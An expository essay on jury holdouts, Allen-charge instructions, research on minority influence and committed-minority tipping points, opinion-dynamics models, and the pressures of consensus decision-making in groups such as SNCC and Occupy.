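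The Supreme Court reasoned that juries exist to reach unanimity by comparing views, and that a juror should not enter the jury room determined never to change their mind. This is hard to dispute, but by the time a jury reports a deadlock, the dissenters already know how many people disagree with them. An instruction to keep deliberating therefore tells them what the judge would like to happen without adding any evidence about the case.

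An Arizona judge who dissented in a 1949 case imagined how the instruction sounds to a holdout juror. The juror reasons that the majority thinks the defendant is guilty and the trial judge thinks the juror should agree with the majority, so the trial judge must think the defendant is guilty too. The juror also thinks, "I am the one who is keeping everyone from going home". Ten years later the Arizona Supreme Court banned the instruction.

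Defenders of the instruction to keep deliberating cite the cost of a second trial. In the research that Thimsen and colleagues review, juries hung in 6.2% of state cases and no more than 2% of federal ones. Only about a third of the hung cases went to a new trial, and just over half ended in plea bargains or dismissals. Crone argues that appeals over the instruction cancel much of the savings, citing a count of 566 federal appeals between 1964 and 1999. This argument seems weak, since that is only about 16 appeals a year across the country. Nobody knows how many retrials the instruction prevented, because most cases in which judges give it never reach an appeal court.

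Federal law sets few limits on orders to keep deliberating. Since 1926, federal judges have not been allowed to ask a deadlocked jury how its votes divide. In *Jenkins v. United States* (1965), the Supreme Court overturned a conviction because the judge had told the jury, "You have got to reach a decision in this case." The most important later ruling, *Lowenfield v. Phelps* (1988), concerned a Louisiana jury choosing between death and life in prison for a man who had killed five people.

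On the second day, the Lowenfield jury's foreman reported that it could not decide. The judge asked each juror to write down their name and whether further deliberation would help. Eight thought it would and four did not. Some jurors had misunderstood the question, so the judge asked again in slightly different words, and eleven said yes. He then told the jurors to consider one another's views but not to surrender an honest belief just to return a verdict. The jury returned a death sentence half an hour later.

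The U.S. Supreme Court found no coercion. The judge had not singled out the minority, the defence lawyer had not objected, and the jurors were asked whether to keep deliberating, not which sentence to choose. Holdouts and jurors who want to keep deliberating are indeed different groups. When an Iowa judge asked a jury with a single holdout whether more deliberation would help, the foreperson answered for the jury that it would not, because one juror was not following the rules. But the Louisiana jurors had signed their answers, so the one who still said no knew that the judge could see who it was.

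It is hard to tell why the Louisiana jurors agreed within that half-hour. The judge had told them that a deadlock would mean a life sentence, which jurors in Sundby's California cases often did not know. Any juror firmly opposed to death could have prevented it by refusing to change their vote, so fear of a deadlock's consequences does not easily explain the quick agreement. Perhaps the last dissenters were nearly persuaded, or perhaps they thought the judge wanted a verdict. The Court accepted that the speed suggested possible coercion but upheld the sentence.

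Other courts have used the time between the instruction and the verdict as a rough test of coercion, with uneven results. One federal appeals court saw no coercion where the jury deliberated for another four and a half hours, while another saw signs of it where the verdict came after an hour and a half. The test probably misses holdouts who give in slowly.

States are free to be stricter. Like Arizona, the states of Louisiana, South Dakota, Hawaii and Idaho have rejected the instruction, according to Crone. The American Bar Association drafted a replacement that doesn't mention jurors in the minority and encourages all jurors to re-examine their views. By 2022, seven states had adopted it in full. Massachusetts removed the language about jurors in the minority from its own version in 1973.

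Connecticut kept that language. In a case its supreme court decided in 2001, a jury kept reporting deadlock and at one point disclosed that it stood eleven to one. The judge gave the instruction three times, and the jury convicted. The court upheld the conviction, reasoning that repeating an instruction that is not coercive does not make it coercive. This overlooks that jurors who hear the instruction a third time have good reason to think the judge will not accept a deadlock.

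By contrast, the Iowa trial judge refused the prosecutors' request for an Allen instruction, according to the Iowa Court of Appeals (2023). The judge said that the instruction could not produce a verdict consistent with the defendant's constitutional rights when everyone knew that a single person was holding out. Connecticut's court did revise its wording in 2002. Judges there now tell jurors never to change their minds just "to get the case over with", but still ask dissenters to consider whether their opinion is reasonable.

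### Experiments with the instruction

Trial records cannot show what a jury would have done without the instruction, so psychologists tested it on mock jurors. Kassin, Smith and Tulloch (1990), in *Dynamite Charge*, gave 72 people the summary of a tax evasion case and sat each of them in a separate cubicle. They believed they were deliberating with three others by passing notes, but the researchers supplied the notes. Some participants received three notes that disagreed with their verdict, whatever it was. The rest received two that agreed and one that did not. After the third round, half of each group heard an instruction modelled on the Allen charge.

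Minority participants who heard the instruction changed their votes more often, while those who did not hear it showed no shift. This comparison matters more than the one between minority and majority, since outnumbered people tend to give way more anyway. Minority participants who heard the instruction also felt more pressure from the judge and from the other jurors, though the notes they received were no more forceful. Participants in the majority pressed harder in the notes they wrote.

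Thimsen and colleagues report that the instruction also changed what mock jurors thought the rules were: 91% of those who heard it believed that the law required a verdict, compared with 55% of those who did not hear it. This belief is wrong, because a jury may end without agreement. Even the 55% is worrying, since it suggests that many jurors start out thinking that they are not allowed to refuse.

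Cubicles and notes make deliberation easier to control than a real argument, but they also remove much of what defines a jury. Three years later, in *Effects of the Dynamite Charge on the Deliberations of Deadlocked Mock Juries*, Smith and Kassin (1993) had students deliberate face to face. The students read the transcript of an assault trial and said how they would vote, and Smith and Kassin used their answers to form six-person juries split four to two. Of the 1,011 students who took part, the analysis covers the 378 on 63 deadlocked juries.

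The main result held up. Jurors in the minority felt coerced by the instruction and changed their votes, while jurors in the majority felt less pressure than they would have without it. This is consistent with the earlier experiment, in which the majority pressed harder, since people who think the judge is on their side have less reason to doubt themselves. The instruction also sped up deliberation, but only in juries that leaned towards conviction. The experiment used one assault case and student jurors, which is not enough to establish that real juries behave the same way. If they do, an instruction that sounds neutral would mostly help prosecutors.

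The students in both experiments lost nothing by going along with a pretend conviction, so they may have yielded more easily than jurors who have to live with the result. But they also never faced another night in a hotel, so the experiments probably understate the pressure of confinement. Smith and Kassin said it was still unclear which part of the instruction changes votes. The softened versions may therefore work as their drafters hope, or jurors may hear anything the judge says after a deadlock as an order to finish.

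An authority's request was enough to sway dissenters who were rested and free to go home that day. Tiredness cannot explain these results, because the researchers assigned the instruction at random and people who heard it were no more tired than people who did not.

### Whether tired people agree more

Holdouts who explain why they gave in tend to give reasons other than tiredness. Johnny Galvan, in the Lucio case, needed to look for work. Larché had stopped taking the process seriously, and the two jurors who disowned their guilty votes after Harvey Weinstein's 2025 retrial blamed bullying. But tired people may misjudge how tiredness affected them, so these accounts don't settle whether it played a part.

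The clearest experimental support comes from research on false confessions. Frenda, Berkowitz and colleagues, in *Sleep deprivation and false confessions* (2016), had 88 people work at computers after warning them not to press the Escape key because it would destroy data. Later, half of them slept in the laboratory and half stayed awake all night. In the morning, each was asked to sign a statement that falsely said they had pressed the key. At the first request, 18% of the rested participants and 50% of the sleepless ones signed. After a second request, the figures rose to 39% and 68%.

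That is a large effect, and signing a false statement because someone in charge asks for it is similar to voting for a verdict one doubts. But participants could easily think they had hit a key by accident, whereas a juror knows what they believe. Participants also did not have to resist a group, and signing had no serious consequences. A signature also does not show whether the person had come to believe the statement.

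A second experiment bears on belief more directly. Häusser, Leder and colleagues, in *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* (2016), found that people who had gone a night without sleep relied more on an adviser's answers when making estimates. The difference was larger when the adviser was only moderately competent. This suggests that a sleepless juror might really be persuaded by the others, and for worse reasons than a rested one. (They might also gain from good advice, as the sleepless participants did when the adviser was highly competent.)

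The most famous study of tired decision-makers is much less reliable. *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011) examined 1,112 rulings by Israeli parole judges. Prisoners won about 65% of cases at the start of a session and almost none at the end, and the rate returned to about 65% after a meal break. Many people took this as proof that hungry or tired judges refuse parole.

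Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the order of cases was not random. The parole boards tried to finish all the cases from one prison before a break, and prisoners without lawyers, who lose far more often, tended to come last. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern survived when they allowed for legal representation. In 2016 the psychologist Andreas Glöckner pointed out that favourable rulings take longer, so judges who avoid starting a long case just before lunch would produce some of the same decline even if they weren't tired. The true effect of fatigue may be small, and is in any case much smaller than the raw figures suggest.

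Even taken at face value, the parole study would show that tired judges fall back on refusal, the safe and familiar answer, not that tired people give way to others. A tired holdout who did the same might repeat their original vote. That would fit the jury simulations by Burghardt and colleagues, in which jurors become less likely to change their view the longer they have held it.

Much of the wider belief that effort wears down resistance came from research on "ego depletion", the idea that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Early experiments supported this, but large replications mostly did not. In 2016 Martin Hagger, Nikos Chatzisarantis and colleagues tested more than 2,100 participants in 23 laboratories and found an effect of 0.04 standard deviations, too small to distinguish from zero. Supporters of the theory objected that the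 task was poor. Kathleen Vohs and colleagues then ran a larger test in 36 laboratories, using tasks that researchers in the field had helped choose, and reported an effect of 0.06 in 2021.

These replications are strong evidence against the claim that a few minutes of mental effort make people noticeably weaker-willed. They provide little evidence about the effects of four days of argument or a night on a hard bench, because the tasks were short and the participants had slept. So the failure to replicate ego depletion removes one popular explanation for why holdouts yield, but it doesn't contradict the sleep experiments.

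None of these experiments kept a group awake and then required it to agree, so the evidence that tiredness by itself makes holdouts give in is indirect. Most of it concerns people who had lost a whole night's sleep. Extending it to the Sheldon jurors, who went 84 hours without beds, seems reasonable. Most jurors today sleep at home or in a hotel, and for them there is better evidence for the pressure of being told to return the next day and keep trying than for the effect of tiredness.

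## Minorities that win by refusing to move

Most jury holdouts end up joining the majority, but a few of the jurors in Sundby's cases who held out for a life sentence won the others back. They may have had better arguments, but a small group can also prevail because it never changes its position while everyone else remains willing to adjust. Psychologists and physicists have tried to find out how much influence a group can gain from this alone.

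### The blue slides

In 1969 the social psychologist Serge Moscovici, with Elisabeth Lage and Martine Naffrechoux, reversed Asch's line experiment by planting a minority of actors instead of a majority. They put people in groups of six, checked that everyone had normal colour vision, and asked them to name aloud the colours of 36 slides, all blue but varying in brightness. Two people in each group were actors. In some groups the actors called every slide green, and in others they called 24 green and 12 blue.

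When the confederates never wavered, the other members answered "green" 8.42% of the time, according to *Minority Influence*, a review of the field by Butera, Falomir-Pichastor and colleagues (2016). The figure was 1.25% when the confederates wavered, and 0.25% among people who judged the slides privately, without confederates. Consistency clearly made a difference, but a small one, as more than nine answers in ten were still "blue".

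The participants then took a test alone, naming colours that ran gradually from blue to green. Those who had heard the consistent pair began saying "green" earlier than the control group. The shift was larger among people who had not given in aloud, as Moscovici and Personnaz (1980) later reported. Their judgement had moved while their public answers stayed the same, which is the opposite of public compliance, and Moscovici called it conversion. He thought that people who disagree with a majority worry about their standing in the group, while people who disagree with a stubborn few wonder what those few can see, and look again.

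A 1976 experiment compared minority and majority influence. Participants gave green answers 10.07% of the time when four of them faced a consistent pair, and 40.16% of the time when two of them faced a consistent majority of four. But only the consistent pair shifted participants' results on the private colour test. A consistent minority therefore seemed to affect what people said less than a majority did, but to affect what they saw more.

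In a 1974 study that Butera and colleagues describe, a minority was more persuasive when its answers varied with the brightness of the slides than when it repeated one answer. Some confederates always said "green", while others said "green" to slides of one brightness and "green-blue" to slides of the other. Participants thought the confederates who varied their answers were more confident and better at seeing colours. They were apparently looking for signs that the minority was responding to something real.

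The most striking evidence for conversion has held up badly. Staring at a blue slide and then at a white screen produces a yellow-orange afterimage, while a green slide produces a reddish-purple one. Moscovici and Personnaz found that after hearing a minority call blue slides green, people reported afterimages closer to reddish-purple, as if they had begun to see green. Other researchers then got the same shift when they described the dissenter as speaking for a majority. Robin Martin noticed in the 1990s that the original slide let through a good deal of green light. With a pure blue slide, the afterimages shifted the other way. The most likely explanation is that people look harder at the slide after hearing a strange answer, whoever gives it.

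In 1994 Wendy Wood and colleagues pooled the existing studies and found that minorities generally have more influence on private and indirect measures than on what people say in public, as Moscovici had claimed. They did not find support for his other claim, that majorities produce only public compliance. This fits the jury research, in which the majority seems to have truly persuaded some jurors who held out for a life sentence.

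Almost none of this work tests persistence over time. In *Minority Influence: An Agenda for Study of Social Change*, Prislin (2022) counted 271 studies of minority influence published between 1960 and 2020, and noted that most studies of social influence expose people to a single appeal or meeting. Prislin concludes that minorities can prevail, but only in tightly limited circumstances. The colour experiments are therefore good evidence that a consistent minority can make others reconsider, but weak evidence about what happens when that minority holds out for days.

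### A committed quarter

In *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention* (2018), Centola, Becker and colleagues had participants meet a committed minority repeatedly. They recruited 194 people online and divided them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round, the software paired people at random and showed each pair a picture of a face. The pair earned money if both people typed the same name for it and lost money if they did not. Participants did not know how large their group was and saw only their own choices and their partners'. Every group soon settled on one name.

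The researchers then added confederates who always used a different name. In five groups, confederates made up at most 21% of the total. By the last round, an average of only 6% of the other members were using the new name, and people who tried it tended to go back. In the other five groups, confederates made up between 25% and 31%, and between 72% and 100% of the other members were using the new name by the end. In one matched pair of groups, a single extra confederate made the difference between failure and success.

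The confederates had no reasons to give, because any name for a face is as good as any other. *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms* (2024), a review, describes them as computer bots. Participants who switched were acting sensibly, since they were paid to match their partners and now kept meeting partners who used the new name. The experiment shows that persistence can overturn a convention, but it provides little evidence about whether persistence can change a belief, because people can start using a new name for a face without changing their minds about anything.

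Ten groups are also too few to fix a threshold, and Centola and colleagues say they do not expect 25% to hold everywhere. Other estimates vary widely, and the 2024 review gives a range of 3.5% to 40%. *The Pareto effect in tipping social networks* (Everall, Tschofenig and colleagues, 2025) found an average of 24% in simulations and 27% in empirical studies, with a range of 10% to 43%. These averages are close to 25%, but the paper counted only cases in which a minority position became the majority one, so it can show how large successful minorities were but not how often minorities of the same size failed.

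Some of the variation depends on who talks to whom. *Enhancing the Cohesion and Influence of Minority Opinions Through Clustering*, an experiment on networks of people, found that placing seven minority members close together slowed their drift towards the majority and increased their influence on it. Jury holdouts with allies also last longer. In simulations in *Committed activists and the reshaping of status-quo social consensus* (Mistry, Zhang and colleagues, 2015), a committed group whose members communicated more than others needed about a tenth as many people to win as a randomly chosen one. Partisan divisions made winning harder, presumably because fewer people on the other side heard the committed group.

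The threshold can also depend on what the minority wants to change. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, repeated the naming game with groups of AI language models. The models drifted towards some names more readily than others, and overturning a favoured name took a larger committed minority.

A convention may also survive after most people have stopped liking it. *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments* (Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler, 2021) reports experiments in which people's preferences gradually moved away from an established norm, and each person had to weigh the benefit of breaking it against the cost of standing out. When participants chose that cost themselves, they set it too high and harmful norms persisted. A stubborn minority in such a group may succeed by showing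 others that they can safely act on what they already want, which is a much better way to win than wearing people down.

### Repeated averaging

The mathematics of persistence is easiest to see in a model that the statistician Morris DeGroot described in 1974. Each person's opinion is a number, such as the amount they think a committee should spend. In every round, each person replaces their opinion with an average of everyone's, including their own, weighted by how much they trust each member.

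Suppose one member is a committed participant, who never gives in, and always holds the opinion *c*. Everyone else holds the opinion *x* and gives the committed member a small weight *e*. After one round their opinion is

*x*′ = *ec* + (1 − *e*)*x*, so that *x*′ − *c* = (1 − *e*)(*x* − *c*).

Each round multiplies their distance from *c* by 1 − *e*, so after *t* rounds a fraction (1 − *e*)^*t* of the original distance remains. If *e* is 0.01, about 37% remains after 100 rounds and about 1% after 460.

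| Weight on the committed member | Rounds until half the gap remains | Rounds until 1% remains |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7 | 44 |
| 0.01 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 693 | 4,603 |

Given unlimited rounds, the others all converge on *c*, the opinion of the one person who never updates, even if they start with different opinions. Each round, the distance between *c* and the opinion furthest from it shrinks to at most 1 − *e* times what it was. A smaller weight slows the process, but the outcome doesn't depend on the weight, the others' starting opinions, or whether *c* is a good answer.

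The others are making a recognisable mistake. Like a repeated jury ballot, a view heard for the hundredth time adds almost no evidence, but in this model they move by the same fraction of the gap each time. The result holds only if they keep doing that. Suppose they start with a weight of 0.01 and reduce it by 1% every round. The weights then add up to 1 over all time, and about 37% of the gap remains however long the talk lasts. What matters is whether the total weight, summed over every round, is finite. (Burghardt's simulated jurors, who harden the longer they hold a view, stop moving in a similar way.)

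A second committed camp changes the outcome as well. Suppose one camp always says *a* and the other always says *b*, and everyone else gives them weights *e* and *f*. The others then settle at

*x*\* = (*ea* + *fb*) / (*e* + *f*),

and their distance from that point shrinks by a factor of 1 − *e* − *f* each round. If one camp wants to spend nothing, the other wants to spend £100,000, and the weights are 0.01 and 0.03, everyone else drifts to £75,000 and stays there. The camps never join them, so there is no consensus, even after a million rounds. If people trust the camps in different proportions, they settle at different figures between the two.

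The uncommitted members' original opinions don't affect the result unless those members keep giving some weight *g* to their own first opinion, *x*₀. If they all start at *x*₀ and do this, and there is one committed member, they settle at (*ec* + *gx*₀)/(*e* + *g*), where *c* is the committed member's opinion and *e* is the weight each of them gives it. If *g* equals *e*, they stop halfway between *x*₀ and *c*. People who are trying to be reasonable may well drop their first opinion after a while, since they have already taken it into account. The committed member gains from this because they never drop theirs.

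### Copying, memory and the ten per cent threshold

Many disputes have no middle position, so people must choose between two views. In the voter model, a standard tool in the physics of opinion, each person holds view A or view B, and at each step a randomly chosen person adopts the view of another randomly chosen person. *The Emergence of Consensus* (2017) notes that in models of this general kind even a minority with no special commitment has some chance of swaying everyone. In a group of twelve, a lone dissenter who copies as readily as everyone else has a one-in-twelve chance, because by symmetry each member is equally likely to be the source of the view that everyone ends up holding.

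If the dissenter never copies anyone, that chance rises to certainty. The other eleven may all agree on B for a long time, but sooner or later one of them copies the dissenter and the group is split again, so only unanimity on A can last. Physicists call a person like this a zealot. *Opinion response functions are key to understanding tipping of social conventions* (Wyse and Foxall, 2024) shows that in a large population where a fraction *C* is committed to A, the share still holding B falls in proportion to exp(−*Ct*), where *t* is the number of times the average person has listened to someone. If one person in a thousand is committed, the share holding B falls to 1% of its starting level after the average person has listened about 4,600 times.

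In 2003 the physicist Mauro Mobilia asked whether a single zealot could sway an infinite population. The answer depends on who can copy whom. Each person copied their current view from a neighbour, who copied it from another neighbour, and so on back along a random path. On a line or a flat grid, that path is certain to reach the zealot eventually, so the zealot wins. In three dimensions it may never reach the zealot, so the zealot's influence fades with distance. A jury is much too small and well connected for distance to protect its members.

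People usually need to hear an unfamiliar view more than once before they adopt it, which can protect them from being won over. In *Social consensus through the influence of committed minorities* (Xie, Sreenivasan and colleagues, 2011), each simulated person holds view A, view B or both. A randomly chosen speaker voices one of their views to a randomly chosen listener. If the listener already holds that view, both keep only that view. Otherwise the listener adds it to their own. Everyone starts with B except a committed fraction *p*, who hold only A and never change.

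A person who hears A for the first time holds both views for a while. If most people are still saying B, that person will probably hear B next and forget A. When *p* is below about 9.8%, these relapses offset the conversions, and in a very large population most people keep holding B. Just above that level, support for B falls from about 65% of the population to zero.

The popular claim that a committed 10% can change a society comes from this model, but it leaves out several of the model's assumptions. In the main calculation, everyone can talk to everyone, nobody on the majority side is committed, and neither view has any advantage. Simulations of sparser networks behaved similarly, with somewhat different thresholds. The model also has no penalty for changing views, and Xie and colleagues suggest that it suits changes people make without much deliberation. Few political or moral disputes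 meet these conditions, and Centola and colleagues reported that their results did not agree with a threshold of 10%.

Memory explains much of the gap between the two figures. Wyse and Foxall analysed a model in which people remember the last *M* opinions they heard and hold whichever is most common. With *M* = 1 this is the voter model, and any committed minority wins. With *M* = 3, let *r* be the chance that the next opinion someone hears is A. An uncommitted person holds A if at least two of the last three opinions were A, which has a probability of 3*r*² − 2*r*³. In a steady state,

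*r* = *C* + (1 − *C*)(3*r*² − 2*r*³).

Apart from unanimity at *r* = 1, a steady state requires *C* = *u*/(1 + *u*), where *C* is the committed share of the population and *u* = *r*(1 − 2*r*). The largest possible *u* is 1/8, at *r* = 1/4, so the largest possible *C* is 1/9. If more than a ninth of the population is committed, the only steady state is the one in which everybody holds A.

Longer memories raise the threshold. It is about 24% for a memory of 11 or 12 opinions and 31% for a memory of 25, and it approaches one half as memory grows without limit. Centola and colleagues estimated that their participants used between 9 and 13 past rounds. A minority therefore has great difficulty wearing down people who remember everything they have heard and count it all equally. Participants in the averaging model are at the opposite extreme, because they keep no separate record of why they used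 to think differently.

However, in a finite group, a threshold of this kind only delays the committed side. Xie and colleagues found that in any group where everyone can talk to everyone, chance encounters eventually bring everyone to the committed view, even when the committed fraction is below the threshold. The exception is when some people on the other side are committed too. Above the threshold, the time needed grows only with the logarithm of the group's size, while below it, the time grows exponentially with size. A large town could therefore hold out for longer than anyone will ever wait, but a committee of twelve has very little protection.

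### Conviction or immovability

A member who keeps refusing might be responding to something the others have missed, or might be the kind of person who never changes their mind. Whether persistence should persuade depends on how common each kind is. Suppose a tenth of people never give up any view, while everyone else always sticks with a correct view and gives up a mistaken one with a probability of 0.2 in each round of discussion. The chance that a person with a mistaken view is still holding out after *n* rounds is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^*n*. Someone with a correct view is always still there, so *n* rounds of refusal favour the view by odds of

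1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8^*n*) to 1.

The odds are about 5 to 1 after ten rounds and 9 to 1 after twenty, and they never pass 10 to 1. By then, almost anyone who is wrong and still refusing is immovable, so further refusal adds almost no evidence. If half of all people were immovable, the odds could never pass 2 to 1. Real people with correct views also give up when they are tired or isolated, which makes refusal even weaker evidence.

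The people watching rarely know how many of their companions are immovable, so they look for other clues, such as whether something else could explain the disagreement. In a 1984 experiment that Butera and colleagues describe, a dissenting minority shifted people's judgement of lengths on an indirect measure. The minority lost all its influence when the experimenters told participants beforehand that the task involved optical illusions, which let them attribute the odd answers to error.

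Another clue is how the minority speaks. In experiments on political questions, Gabriel Mugny had people read texts by minority groups, with slogans that made the group sound either rigid or flexible. A rigid group might declare itself "absolutely" in favour of an extreme position on every theme, and a flexible one "rather" in favour on some of them. Participants rated both as equally consistent, but the flexible groups generally had more influence on what people openly said. Other studies found that rigid minorities can push people further away from their position. Prislin also notes that a minority needs to stand firm while acknowledging other positions, or it will look rigid.

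These clues are fairly easy to fake, though. Mugny's groups differed only in their slogans, and a member who never intends to move can also say "rather" and nod while others speak. Moscovici's confederates, the most consistent people in the experiments, called the slides green without believing it, because he had asked them to. Economists who study bargaining have worked out how much someone can gain by being mistaken for a person who will never concede.

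Even real conviction is weak evidence that a minority's position is better, because people differ in how much they mind standing alone. Andreoni and colleagues found that the people who started changes in their experiments were more willing to take risks and disliked conformity more than others. Their readiness to break with the group came partly from temperament, which didn't depend on whether the new norm was better.

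A stubborn member can be useful to a group even if the group does not move towards them. In 1983 Charlan Nemeth and Joel Wachtler asked people in groups of six to find a standard figure hidden in more complicated ones. Some participants heard two confederates, who were right in some groups and wrong in others, name a difficult figure that other people had missed. Whether or not the confederates were right, participants who heard this minority found more correct figures that nobody had mentioned, without making more new mistakes. Participants facing a majority of four were more likely to copy its answers. A committee with one immovable member might therefore benefit from rechecking its reasoning the first or second time that person objects.

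## Blocks and long meetings in groups that decide by consensus

A committee that has rechecked its reasoning may still face the same member making the same objection. Under majority rule, it can vote and move on. Groups that decide by consensus have usually given up that option because they think outvoting people is a way of ignoring them.

Quakers have run their business meetings by a form of consensus since the seventeenth century. In the 1970s the Movement for a New Society, a Philadelphia group with Quaker roots, adapted the practice for political activists and trained anti-nuclear campaigners to use it. Occupy Wall Street adopted it in 2011. According to *The Anarchism of Occupy Wall Street* (2014), people who had learned the method in earlier global justice protests, or from others who had, formed a "process group" at the first assembly.

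### From proposal to decision

Seeds for Change, a British training co-operative, sets out the usual steps in *Consensus Decision Making* (2010). Someone explains the issue, and members say what they want or fear before anyone makes a proposal. They then collect ideas and discuss them, and somebody, often the facilitator who runs the meeting, combines the most promising ones into a proposal. The group amends it to meet the remaining concerns. The facilitator then tests for agreement, and each member can give one of four answers:

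| Answer | What the member means | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | I support this and will help carry it out | Counts towards a decision |
| Reservations | I have doubts but will let it pass | Does not stop the proposal |
| Stand aside | I can't support this, but I won't stop the group | Does not stop the proposal |
| Block | I fundamentally disagree with the core of this | Stops the proposal |

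The group has a decision if nobody blocks, members actively agree, and there are "not too many" reservations or stand-asides. The guide gives no number for "too many", so somebody has to judge how many that is. If someone blocks, the group looks for a new proposal. Polletta (2013) adds in *Consensual decision-making* that the cycle of discussion and amendment may repeat until members agree or postpone the issue, and that some groups settle for near-unanimity.

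Suppose a housing co-operative wants to rent its spare room to paying guests. One member works nights and worries about noise, so the group limits guests to weekends. Another dislikes the idea but stands aside. A third believes a co-operative should never make money from housing, and blocks the plan. No change to the timetable will meet that objection. The others can drop the plan, persuade the blocker, or raise the plan again each month.

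These steps have no time limit. Seeds for Change lists "sufficient time" among the conditions for consensus, along with a common goal, trust and good facilitation, and recommends the basic process for groups of up to 15 or 20 people. Many groups that use the process are larger, short of time, or both.

### The people who were still awake

The Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC), which student protesters founded in 1960 to fight racial segregation in the American South, left unusually good records of what happens when meetings run long. Its members wanted consensus for practical reasons. A decision could get someone killed, and they were reluctant to let a majority take that risk on another person's behalf. Polletta adds that the Southern Black students who founded SNCC wanted to stop Northern students from taking it over by parliamentary manoeuvres.

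Mary King, who was on the staff, described the meetings in a December 2011 essay, which has appeared in Spanish as *Lo corto y lo largo al crear democracia* (King, 2011). Anyone present could speak, and the group discussed and reworded a proposal until no one objected. A major decision might take three days and two nights. King admitted that whoever had stayed and was "still awake" sometimes made the decision.

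King was remembering events from almost fifty years earlier, but documents from the time support the account. A SNCC staff paper, apparently from late 1964, describes a meeting that had shrunk to 50 or 60 people, too few for anyone to be sure they represented the staff. Many of the others had got fed up and gone back to their projects without saying what was on their minds. Those who stayed tried to speak for the people who had left, and to explain why so few had spoken even before the meeting emptied. Some blamed the heat, or the church pews that had everyone facing the backs of other people's heads, and others thought people felt intimidated.

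SNCC's meetings did not get much shorter. In February 1965 about 250 field workers met in Atlanta for seven days, as The Harvard Crimson reported in *The Atlanta Conference*. At the end, SNCC announced that it would not recruit volunteers for a Mississippi project as it had the summer before.

An earlier SNCC meeting was run differently. According to the minutes from December 1963, the first few days were open discussion, and then the executive committee met in private to make final decisions based on the larger group's consensus. Most people could leave before the end, but a small committee had to judge what the group had agreed to.

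A long meeting can reach consensus on a proposal that most people opposed at the start if opponents leave faster than supporters. Suppose that 60 people oppose a proposal and 40 support it. Many of the opponents have early shifts, so a quarter of those still present leave each hour, while only a tenth of the remaining supporters do. After three hours, about 25 opponents and 29 supporters remain, and a majority vote would pass the proposal. After fourteen hours, about one opponent and nine supporters remain. Once that opponent leaves, the nine supporters can pass the proposal unanimously, although nobody has changed their mind.

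In this example, opponents can hold out much longer under consensus than under majority voting. They lose their majority in under three hours, but they keep their veto as long as one of them stays awake. An organised minority can arrange that by taking turns, but people who don't know one another, or don't realise that the question will come back at two in the morning, probably won't.

It is less clear that exhausting meetings led SNCC to abandon consensus in 1964 and 1965. Historians have usually explained the change by the group's growth and its turn towards Black Power, which made participatory democracy look ineffective. Francesca Polletta, a sociologist who studies how movements make decisions, argues in *How Participatory Democracy Became White* that neither explanation is enough. Mike Miller, who spent four years on SNCC's staff, concludes in *Prefigurative Politics and the Student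 Nonviolent Coordinating Committee* that the search for consensus could not survive the ideological debates after 1964. If he is right, SNCC would have abandoned consensus even if its meetings had been less exhausting.

### Outwaiting the group, or being blamed for the delay

A block gives more power to someone who likes things as they are, because delay hurts almost only the people who want change. The blocker only has to attend meetings and say no, while the others have to keep finding time for new proposals. If the group has to act by a deadline, the blocker can win by holding out until it passes.

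Sometimes nobody plans the delay. In October 2011 John Lewis, a congressman who had chaired SNCC in the 1960s, came to speak to Occupy Atlanta. The assembly discussed whether to hear him straight away. Many people were willing, but some objected that no one's voice should count for more than anyone else's, and the discussion ended without consensus. Lewis had another engagement and left without speaking.

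The Polish parliament had a much stronger form of the block, the *liberum veto*. At first any member could stop a single law by calling out an objection. Later, one member could end the whole session and cancel everything it had passed. Neighbouring powers bribed members to use the veto, and the parliament could hardly legislate. Poland's constitution of 1791 abolished it, though the country lost its independence soon afterwards.

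Delay can also put pressure on the blocker to give in. Socialist Worker's *The limits of consensus* (2011), an article the American newspaper first published in 2000, criticises the meetings that planned the 1999 protests against the World Trade Organization in Seattle. Some of these meetings lasted six hours or more. According to the article, such a meeting can end with a vague compromise, with the group splitting into smaller ones that go their own way, or with the individuals "holding up" the meeting feeling compelled to give in so that the group can reach a decision.

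Majorities on American juries apply similar pressure when they tell a lone holdout that a deadlock would be her fault. Unlike a juror, a member of a co-operative can leave, but if she stays she may have to share meals with the people she blocked and will face them again at the next monthly meeting. *The limits of consensus* is a polemic for majority rule and does not name anyone who gave in. It is evidence that activists recognised the pressure, but not of how often blockers yielded to it.

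Kim Foale (2025), in *Consensus decision making sucks*, writes from inside the anarchist movement after twenty years in such groups. Foale has repeatedly seen a first veto, or something people took for one, end a group. Members of a new group often barely know one another, yet each has power over something the others care about. Foale compares this to a poker game in which every player bets everything on every hand.

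Many groups therefore restrict blocking. Some require at least two people to block, or ask the blocker to offer an alternative or a way of finding one. Others allow blocks only when a proposal threatens the group's basic purpose, or limit each person to a few blocks in a lifetime. These rules make it harder for one stubborn member to obstruct the group. But requiring two blockers also prevents a lone member who has noticed a real danger from blocking, so the group has to decide whether it minds that more than obstruction.

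### Silence as assent

Most members never block anything. Toward the end of a long meeting, a facilitator asks for objections, hears none and records a decision. Some of the silent people agree. Others may not have followed the last amendment, may be afraid of the person who proposed it, or may know that one more question would keep everybody there another half-hour.

The Seeds for Change guide asks for "active agreement", and many groups have members raise a coloured card or make a hand signal so that nobody mistakes inaction for a yes. This catches people who have stopped listening, but it is less useful with someone who wants to go home, because raising a green card is the quickest way to leave. Their agreement would be public compliance, and the minutes would record it like anyone else's.

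Foale describes helping to organise feminist and queer festivals that typically began with a meeting of about 30 people, where three to five talked and most of the others said nothing. Over the following weeks most people stopped coming, until two or three were running the festival. Nobody asked the others why they had left. The group still called its decisions consensus, which was true in the sense that the people who remained probably agreed.

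### What critics say about time and friendship

The best-known criticism of such groups is *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay by the feminist Jo Freeman that circulated in the early 1970s. Freeman wrote about women's liberation groups that avoided formal rules and leaders. She argued that every group has a structure, whether or not it admits to one, and that groups of friends take over where there are no formal rules. The friends talk between meetings, listen more carefully to one another and ignore outsiders whose approval they don't need.

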